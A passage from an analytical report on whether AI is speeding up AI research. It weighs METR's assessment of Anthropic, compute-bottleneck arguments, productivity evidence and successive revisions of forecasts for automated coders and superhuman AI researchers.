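This unevenness could produce growth spurts. A spurt ends when most of the remaining training work is in parts that AI cannot speed up, or when the part that AI is improving gets close to its limit. For example, kernels are the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If they run at 50 per cent of their maximum possible efficiency, research can at most double their efficiency.

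Suppose AI closes half of the remaining gap to maximum efficiency every month. Efficiency rises from 50 per cent to 75, then to 87.5 and then to about 94, so the monthly gains are 50 per cent, 17 per cent and 7 per cent. An analyst who saw only the first month and expected its gain to repeat would predict a 130-fold improvement within a year.

Some other algorithms have much more room to improve, so one spurt could follow another. Forecasters who measure the self-improvement loop during a spurt still need to know which parts of training are improving and how far each is from its limit. Otherwise they may mistake a spurt of easy optimisation for self-sustaining acceleration.

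### Doing more with the same chips

In one reply to the bottleneck argument, Forethought says that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Sceptics answer that the experiments that matter are close to the scale of the largest models. Better algorithms do not make more of these experiments possible, because the same efficiency gains also make the largest models more capable.

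Forethought responds that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years. The world can therefore run far fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, but weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, because some of the measured progress came from old ideas that became more valuable with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. That progress would have continued even if researchers had found fewer new ideas.

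Past discoveries offer less support for relying on small experiments. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports that the largest algorithmic advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers could not simply scale them up from smaller versions. But laboratories with growing budgets had less reason to look for smaller tests. Gundlach and colleagues measured the transformer's growing advantage in very small models, although they already knew which design to test.

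AI researchers might also save compute by thinking harder about which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (2026) includes a test of this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In one version, the model could not sit idle during an experiment until it had generated at least 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text). This version was 1.38 times as compute-efficient, a gain equal to about 1.4 months of ordinary progress on the same measure. However, the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. The total cost also rose by 53 per cent.

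Longer reasoning also brought limited gains in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out the later stages of training another model. On a test of school mathematics, the agents made about 90 per cent of their improvement in the first half of their token budget, and the remaining 11 million or so tokens added only 2.1 points. On harder tasks, extra reasoning helped the agents refine their original strategy but did not lead them to a better one.

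These results suggest that current agents can use reasoning to replace only a little experimental hardware. They are weaker evidence about future agents, which might choose a better strategy at the start. Forethought also expects laboratories to use whichever route needs the fewest chips, such as better experiments, better data or better tools around a finished model. A bottleneck would then stop progress only if it affected every important route.

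### Buying more chips

Companies can use the money that more capable AI earns to buy more chips, so their hardware need not stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that individual firms are already doing this. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. However, outside investors still provide most of the money these companies spend.

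A laboratory can get more research hardware immediately by taking it from customers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and limited compute came up in ten of the interviews as a reason to keep the best models for internal use. One researcher thought that $100,000 of compute might do work that would cost $1 million in AI researchers' salaries. But a laboratory that already uses 40 per cent of its chips for research can increase that amount at most 2.5-fold, and it would lose its revenue from customers by doing so.

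Research depends on how quickly companies can finance, build and power new data centres. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such limits may not matter much in the short term. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion.

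Over a longer period, a strong bottleneck would make the effect of full automation modest. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, labour and hardware have equal weight, AI labour is practically unlimited, and a laboratory's research hardware grows 3.3-fold a year, like the world's stock of AI chips. Research effort would double once and then grow no faster than the hardware. With a return to research of 1, algorithmic efficiency would eventually grow 3.3-fold a year too, close to the threefold rate that Cunningham and colleagues assume for recent years.

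## What measurements of AI-assisted research show

The return to research and the strength of a compute bottleneck are hard to measure separately. Both affect how fast a laboratory's models improve, as does everything else that helps or hinders its research. If AI is bringing a self-sustaining acceleration closer, the pace of improvement should be rising, and AI should account for a growing part of the rise. For a long time, outsiders could observe that pace only through released models. In the autumn of 2026, METR examined the internal records of one laboratory, Anthropic.

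### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, and spending on AI agents. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mainly to analyse the data.

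METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the estimate includes unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October. Anthropic published an earlier figure of 1.7 with its Claude Haiku 5.5 model. METR attributes the difference to data on newer, unreleased models.

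METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now causes most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. AI mainly helps human researchers work faster. It could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although staff described "signs of life".

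*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the AI-attributable speed-up implied by the 80 per cent guess at 1.7. This is roughly the result if AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 is 1.74). In the simple model based on Fermi's pile, where the speed-up equals 1/(1 − *k*), a speed-up of 1.74 gives a *k* of 0.43. With the same 80 per cent share, the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3, give 0.19 and 0.58. By coincidence, those are close to the loop strengths implied by Naam and by Cunningham and colleagues, who define the loop differently.

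This is the closest anyone has come to measuring *k*, but the estimate is too rough to date the threshold. If AI contributed nothing in October 2025 and *k* keeps rising by the same amount each year, it would reach 1 in 16 months on the central estimate, in less than nine months at the top of METR's range, and in more than four years at the bottom. Nobody knows whether *k* rises that evenly. The figure of 1.9 is an average for the whole year, so it doesn't show whether the pace was still increasing in October.

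### How firm the doubling is

The estimate depends on how analysts draw the trend. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative analyses gave speed-ups of between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The first explanation would matter because the speed-up depends on the earlier rate. If the index now rises by 29 points a year, the speed-up is 1.9 if the earlier rate was 15 points a year, but 1.4 if it was 21.

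The estimated speed-up also depends on when the faster trend is assumed to begin. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses this problem using earlier data, up to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it began with Opus 4.6, released only two months before Mythos Preview, growth rose to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. With so few models after the break, a single strong one can more than double the estimate.

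Part of the acceleration may also have been a one-off jump. Mythos belongs to a new family of models, larger than Opus, and a forum user redrew METR's graph to account for this in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026). A jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate matched the data quite well, while a jump alone did not. This is an informal reading of a graph, but it shows how much the future pace depends on the shape of the trend. If the earlier rate was 15.5 points a year, a gain of 29 points in one year could come from steady growth at a new rate of 29, or from a jump of about four points plus growth of 25. The next year's gain would be 29 points in the first case and 25 in the second.

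A jump would also be harder to attribute to AI. Mythos could not help researchers until they had a working version of it, so its development must have depended on earlier models, larger scale or human ideas. The models trained afterwards are a better test of whether Mythos sped up research.

The index covers only tasks that are easy to check, and METR warns that it may exaggerate the improvement in broader abilities. Epoch AI similarly warned that the earlier acceleration from reasoning models may not have extended to tasks whose answers are hard to verify. Anthropic's models also solve nearly everything in a growing number of the index's tests, which makes further gains harder to see. METR adds that progress may have been unusually slow before October 2025, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration. But the true acceleration could be larger than the estimate, for example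 if Anthropic is closer to automating research than METR thinks.

Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of the acceleration, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Seeing the evidence might not settle the matter, because METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

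METR depends on companies for access, and it acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. These are reasons for caution, but METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic more than once. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

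They disagreed again about Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The uncertainty is far larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2, so a safety rule that takes effect at exactly two cannot rely on such a measurement alone.

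METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in its August assessment because its most concrete tests no longer captured further gains.

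### From faster researchers to faster progress

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR does. In informal polls in October, those using the best internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR called this very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into their answers. Even if the figure were accurate, the company as a whole would not progress 12 times as fast.

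One reason is that the work AI does not speed up limits the total gain (Amdahl's law). If programming takes half of a researcher's time, doing it eight times as fast makes the researcher only 1.8 times as productive.

Research also needs compute. Ho and Whitfill estimate from spending that labour has about one-third of the weight in AI research. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1, twelve times as much labour multiplies research effort by the cube root of 12, or about 2.3. If the elasticity is 0.5, it multiplies research effort by only 1.44.

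Faster software progress speeds up capability gains less than proportionally, because models also improve when laboratories train them with more compute. Earlier estimates put annual growth at about 3.6-fold for physical compute and threefold for algorithmic efficiency, so each contributed roughly half of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. If physical compute keeps growing as before, doubling the pace of software progress makes capabilities improve only about 1.5 times as fast.

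The table combines these last two effects, on the assumption that software progress rises in proportion to research effort. The gains would be smaller if researchers duplicated one another's work.

| Gain in research labour | Pace of software progress (elasticity 1) | Pace of capability progress (elasticity 1) | Pace of software progress (elasticity 0.5) | Pace of capability progress (elasticity 0.5) |
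|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.26 | 1.13 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| 4 times | 1.59 | 1.29 | 1.33 | 1.17 |
| 12 times | 2.29 | 1.64 | 1.44 | 1.22 |

By the same calculation, AI would have to make software progress 2.4 times as fast to reach METR's result, in which capabilities improve 1.7 times as fast. That would take almost 14 times as much research labour if the elasticity is 1. If it is 0.5, no amount of labour would be enough, because capabilities could improve at most 1.25 times as fast.

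METR's estimate is therefore hard to reconcile with a strong compute bottleneck, unless the index overstates progress or AI caused less of it than estimated. Another possibility is that AI makes better use of compute as well as adding labour. If AI quadrupled research labour and also let the same chips run twice as many useful experiments, research effort would rise 2.5 times at an elasticity of 1. Capabilities would then improve about 1.76 times as fast, which is close to METR's estimate.

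There is some evidence that AI can save compute in this way. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Code that engineers have already optimised offers less room for improvement, so the compute needed for Anthropic's own training did not necessarily fall by a factor of 52.

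### Controlled trials, autonomous work and self-reports

Of the remaining evidence, controlled trials can be the most informative because they compare similar work done with and without AI. Measures of what AI can do with little human help come next. People's estimates of their own productivity are less reliable, and counts of code are the least informative about research.

In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers could use AI on some tasks but not on others. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with an interval of 2 to 39 per cent. In February, METR (2026) published results from a later trial, which suggest that AI had started to help. Developers from the first trial finished 18 per cent faster with AI, but the interval ran from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. Newly recruited developers finished 4 per cent faster, with an interval from 15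 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower.

An 18 per cent saving in time makes a person 1.22 times as productive, and a 38 per cent saving makes them 1.6 times as productive. Both figures are far below the gains reported by Anthropic's staff. But the later trial probably missed some of the largest gains, because it was less likely to include the developers and tasks that benefited most from AI. It also tested AI from late 2025 on open-source software, and Anthropic's researchers now have much stronger models.

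Anthropic's index of research that Claude leads measures something closer to full automation. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much each piece of work depended on Claude, so systematic errors in those models' ratings may affect the index.

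Claude's share of tasks rose from 1 to 26 per cent in six months, but so short a record can support very different forecasts. If the share keeps growing by 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach 100 per cent in about February 2028. Many technologies instead spread along an S-curve, on which the odds (the share that has switched divided by the share that hasn't) grow by a constant factor over equal periods. The rise from 1 to 26 per cent multiplied the odds by about 35, and another six months at that rate would bring the share to 92 per cent by February 2027. Research would not necessarily speed up to match. If the remaining 8 per cent included decisions that the rest of the work has to wait for, research might still move at close to the pace of the people making them.

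Time-horizon measurements depend less on the laboratories, but METR is running out of suitable tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. The longest task in the set that Tadepalli used took people 18.5 hours, so a model that can do nearly all the tasks might have a horizon of either days or months. The measurements therefore become less precise at the lengths that matter most for automating research projects.

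Other surveys cover a wider group than Anthropic's internal polls. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest figures of any group, perhaps because they knew that people in past studies had misjudged how much AI helped them. METR objected to an earlier Anthropic staff survey because, among other things, its sample was small and because of how it framed the questions.

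The meaning of such answers is also unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict test for an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up for employees who do everything four times as fast, including thinking, writing and meetings. It calls a benefit that large very unlikely. An employee who finishes one kind of task four times as fast could truthfully report a fourfold gain even if the AI fails this test.

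Counts of code are the most precise figures but the least direct measure of research progress. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its products and systems, and the typical engineer there adds eight times as much code as before coding agents. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. An AI may write longer code than a person would, or code that nobody would have thought worth writing by hand.

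Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the figure still implies a large gain. In all his economic models, coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. For example, if code has a weight of one-third in research output and the elasticity is 1, eight times as much code doubles output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and nobody else has checked his mathematics. Even if productivity did double, capabilities would improve only 1.1 times as fast, according to the table above.

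### Evidence that seems to conflict with METR's result

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.

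Two papers are a small sample, and Anthropic has since trained stronger models. The outcome also agrees with METR's finding that AI mostly assists people instead of making major contributions alone. If agents can do the engineering but can't judge what makes a result worth publishing, they can still save researchers a lot of time. The study is better evidence that AI had not fully automated research by July than that it was failing to speed research up.

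In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to extend his criticism of benchmarks. He looks at the length of task that OpenAI's models complete 80 per cent of the time in the company's own research. This length grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than implied by METR's trend or by the *AI 2027* scenario, an influential forecast of rapid self-improvement. He says the gap between such forecasts and reality is widening.

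Automating short tasks can still save a lot of time. Suppose a researcher's day consists of eight one-hour tasks and an agent attempts six of them with an 80 per cent success rate. The researcher spends two hours on the other tasks, an hour checking the agent's work and 1.2 hours redoing the failures. The day's work then takes 4.2 hours instead of eight, a speed-up of 1.9 times. An agent with a one-hour horizon could therefore nearly double a researcher's output if its mistakes are easy to find.

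Naam compares OpenAI's progress with forecasts, whereas METR compares Anthropic's progress with the company's own earlier pace. Progress can be twice as fast as before and still fall short of an ambitious forecast. Naam also uses little or no data from Anthropic because he thinks the company has not released figures of the same quality.

The benchmarks can still be interpreted in conflicting ways. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast in a way that matters for research, the length of real tasks they can complete should eventually grow faster too. If it doesn't, the acceleration may be largely confined to problems that a computer can grade. Those problems include some useful engineering, so AI could still make models cheaper to train, but the self-improvement loop would strengthen less than we would expect from the index. Comparable figures for real tasks at Anthropic would help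 settle this, especially if they covered the period before October 2025.

Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical report published with the model, put the speed-up at at least 1.5. This is compatible with METR's estimate of about two. The later estimates of 1.7 and 1.9 don't show that progress sped up further within a few weeks, since METR had data on additional models.

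### Data that would improve the estimate

The efficiency measurements and randomised trials that Cunningham and colleagues request would help to interpret METR's result. Measurements at several scales would show how much of Anthropic's progress depends on larger training runs. That part of the progress is weak evidence of how strong the self-improvement loop is. Trials that varied labour and compute would test the 80 per cent guess. If the measured elasticity were only 0.5, AI could hardly be causing most of a doubling unless it also saved a great deal of compute.

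Cunningham and colleagues also need a better measure of how much each new model adds to research effort. On their central assumptions, the loop reaches the threshold when each ECI point adds about 15 per cent to research effort, so a model five points better than its predecessor would have to double that effort. To measure the effect, a company could give a new model to a randomly chosen half of its teams a month before the rest and compare their progress. The comparison would miss some benefits, such as ideas that spread to the other teams, but it would not depend on employees' impressions.

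That result could be checked against the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, but laboratories still don't publish that share. OpenAI reported a hundredfold rise in its internal coding models' share of research compute, but a rise from 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent would mean much less for the loop than one from 0.5 per cent to 50 per cent.

McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks. He objected to releasing more of METR's evidence on the grounds that it would show competitors how to go faster. A total growth rate reveals much less about methods, and Anthropic could publish one every quarter that includes unreleased models. Growth at 1.9 times the old rate in all four quarters of a year would point to a faster but steady pace. Successive quarterly rates of 1.3, 1.7, 2.1 and 2.5 times the old rate have the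 same average but would mean that progress was still accelerating.

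## How forecasts of automated AI research have fared

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for a machine that could match human thinking. Forecasters most often said such a machine was 15 to 25 years away, regardless of the decade they were writing in. If the predicted wait never gets shorter, forecasters are probably not learning much about when the machine will be built.

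Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts'. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that this result came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. They had misread a column recording how each person arrived at a prediction as recording whether the person was an expert. As a result, Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good each appear in both groups.

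Armstrong compared the predictions by profession. Among people working specifically on general AI, 54 per cent predicted it within 10 to 25 years and 8 per cent put it more than 75 years away. Among other AI researchers, the figures were 27 and 23 per cent. The data are sparse, and the gap may only mean that optimists choose to work on general AI. The gap is still a reason to ask who is making a forecast, since many of today's best-known forecasters chose the subject because they thought the threshold might be close.

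Most of these older predictions were published with little of the reasoning behind them, so nobody can tell which assumption failed. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, publishes its model, its parameter values and its changes of mind, so its record is the best available test of whether anyone can forecast automated AI research.

### How the AI Futures model produces a date

The group is best known for *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in April 2025. Its forecasts concern three main milestones before superintelligence:

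- An automated coder is an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world working without AI.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all mental work.

The superhuman AI researcher is the closest of these to full automation of AI research. The model estimates the dates in four steps:

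1. It projects the growth of a leading company's effective compute from trends in chips, staff and software.
2. It sets the amount of effective compute that an automated coder requires.
3. It simulates the feedback loop as AI takes over coding and improves at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill the forecasters call research taste.
4. It repeats the simulation with many parameter values to give a probability for each date, which each forecaster then adjusts by judgement.

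Sceptics would object to the second step, because the required amount is a guess. The forecasters first based it on METR's time horizons, but they admit that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two alternatives. One uses revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, and requires a guess about how much a company with an automated coder would earn. The forecasters prefer the other, which uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

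In the simplest version of the uplift method, the excess of the uplift over 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, the automated coder would arrive in about 21 months, in May 2028. The table replaces one of his estimates at a time with another figure from the same update.

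| Assumption changed | Months from August 2026 | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Present uplift is 4, as in an Anthropic staff survey | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift is 1.2, the top of the range from METR's later trial | 33 | May 2029 |

Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 moves the date by less than four months, while the disagreement about how much AI helps today moves it by about 20 months. This partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint that forecasts depend on an unknowable requirement, because a company can measure present uplift. But the calculation assumes that the excess keeps doubling at the same rate, and nobody has observed an uplift near 20.

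### From *AI 2027* to August 2026

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while his team was working on the *AI 2027* scenario, and his co-authors' medians were later still. The team kept the title because he still thought 2027 was the most likely single year.

In December 2025 the group replaced its model with one that put full automation of coding three to five years later, partly because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025). The Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026) reported the new model's central dates in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* as May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. Kokotajlo's own median for the automated coder was late 2029.

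The dates then began to move earlier again. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder up to mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's median earlier by a similar amount. In August the dates became only slightly earlier, and the forecasters felt somewhat more confident in them. Kokotajlo was struck that he got nearly the same answer from time horizons, uplift and revenue.

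That agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because one person had chosen the parameters for all three methods. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that the forecasters may have subconsciously favoured values that confirmed what they already believed. The model gave a 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030, but one of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, lowered this to 60 per cent to allow for anything the model had left out.

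| Published | Event | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo), May 2031 (model) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 (all authors) |

### The November revision

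The last change followed METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues derived an AI-attributable speed-up of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 per cent under even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's. On 10 November they all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a large deliberate slowdown in development. They put the chance of a top-expert-dominating AI existing before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

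The group had said in August that the world was moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace of *AI 2027*, but in November it said that the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the group recreated the trend in *AI 2027* with its current model and found that the speed-up would not have reached 1.7 on that trend until about April 2027.

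The August comparison combined many indicators, while the November one used only the speed-up. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that in an earlier comparison the group had estimated the speed-up at only 17 per cent of what *AI 2027* had predicted, while revenue had reached 80 per cent of its predicted level. Some of the apparent increase since then may therefore come from better measurement. Naam, using data from inside OpenAI, still finds the world falling further behind the forecasts.

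Lifland and colleagues calculated the new date in several ways.

| Method | Median date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each ECI point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
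| Extend the growth in employees' reported productivity | Mid-2028 |

The medians span about 16 months, much less than the three to five years by which the December model had moved the date. But the methods draw on much of the same recent data from Anthropic, so a mistake in those data would affect most of them. The last four leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates may be too late. Employees may also exaggerate how productive AI makes them, which could push the date too early.

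The earliest date deserves the most suspicion. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, fewer than 4% of simulations reached a speed-up of 1.7 in time, so the filtered forecast relies on the model's fastest simulations. In a typical one of these, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. If the real speed-up had another cause, such as better use of compute, these simulations would match METR's number for the wrong reason, and their later predictions could not be trusted. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date became later, because the two requirements together implied slower growth than in most of the simulations they had kept.

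Lifland and colleagues examined both the parameter values and the structure of the model to find out what went wrong, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. The earlier updates suggest some possible reasons. The December 2025 model gave later dates partly because it assumed small speed-ups before full automation, an assumption that METR's estimate contradicts. Halstead also warned in August that the model's input data dated from the previous December and did not properly account for a rumoured backlog of gains from initial training, which might bring unusually fast progress in 2026. If that backlog explains part of the acceleration, AI contributed less to it.

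METR's own team had not expected much acceleration either, according to Mowshowitz, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks they should have expected it, because OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing fast internal progress for months, and that many of the November revisions corrected an earlier failure to update. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

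### Forecasts of different events

Other forecasts give dates from 2028 to 2050, but many of them concern something other than the automation of AI research.

| Forecast | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team | Likely in 2027 |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | AI completes AI research projects that take people months | Mid-2028, on some tentative extrapolations |
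| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April to May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

Metaculus is a website that combines predictions from anyone who takes part. By late July, about 1,800 people had forecast the first question and about 1,900 the second. The first requires a single system that can pass a text-based Turing test, do well in exams and learn an old video game. The second also requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, which helps to explain why its date is four years later. Neither question is about whether AI can do AI research. A system that passed the first test could still be of no use to a laboratory, which could automate all its research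 without building the robot required by the second.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, published its panel's answers in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions. The experts' answers therefore imply about a 40 per cent chance that it arrives by 2050, half the chance that it arrives before 2100.

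Different definitions cannot explain all of that gap. The panel's event is close to what the AI Futures Project calls top-expert-dominating AI. Lifland and colleagues give roughly the same probability of reaching that level before 2028 as the median expert gives for the panel's event by 2050. The survey came half a year before METR's result, but the AI Futures forecasters already expected much earlier dates then. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That supports earlier dates in general, though good benchmark scores have not always led to useful research.

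Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, are more cautious about dates in their September 2026 paper. They expect AI to be able to do most AI research work within a few years and say that people should take seriously the possibility of full automation in that period. Their most precise forecast is that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if all the research were automated, returns to research stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, and no other bottleneck appeared. They do not think AI's contribution has reached the level needed for such an explosion, but they think newer systems are probably getting close.

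The paper also explains why full automation by itself might not produce that pace. After 2028, the supply of internet text will probably grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress, and some training runs take three months or more. AI might overcome both limits with artificial data and better training methods, but nobody has shown how much either can help. People who agree on the date of full automation could therefore still disagree by years about when an intelligence explosion would happen.

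Field and colleagues held their interviews in August and September 2025, more than a year before the November revisions. Seventeen of the 25 researchers described a path in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then moves on to research. That part has held up so far. The researchers disagreed about what would follow, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading companies. The companies' researchers may know more about their own systems, but people who expect fast progress may be more likely to join those companies. Optimists may have chosen to work on general AI in the same way in the older data.

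The sample represents the field poorly. The interviewers invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. Their definition of research automation was also very broad, covering any system able to "meaningfully contribute" to the most advanced models. AI has arguably met that definition already, so correctly predicting it for 2026 would not show that someone can predict a superhuman AI researcher.

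### What the revisions show

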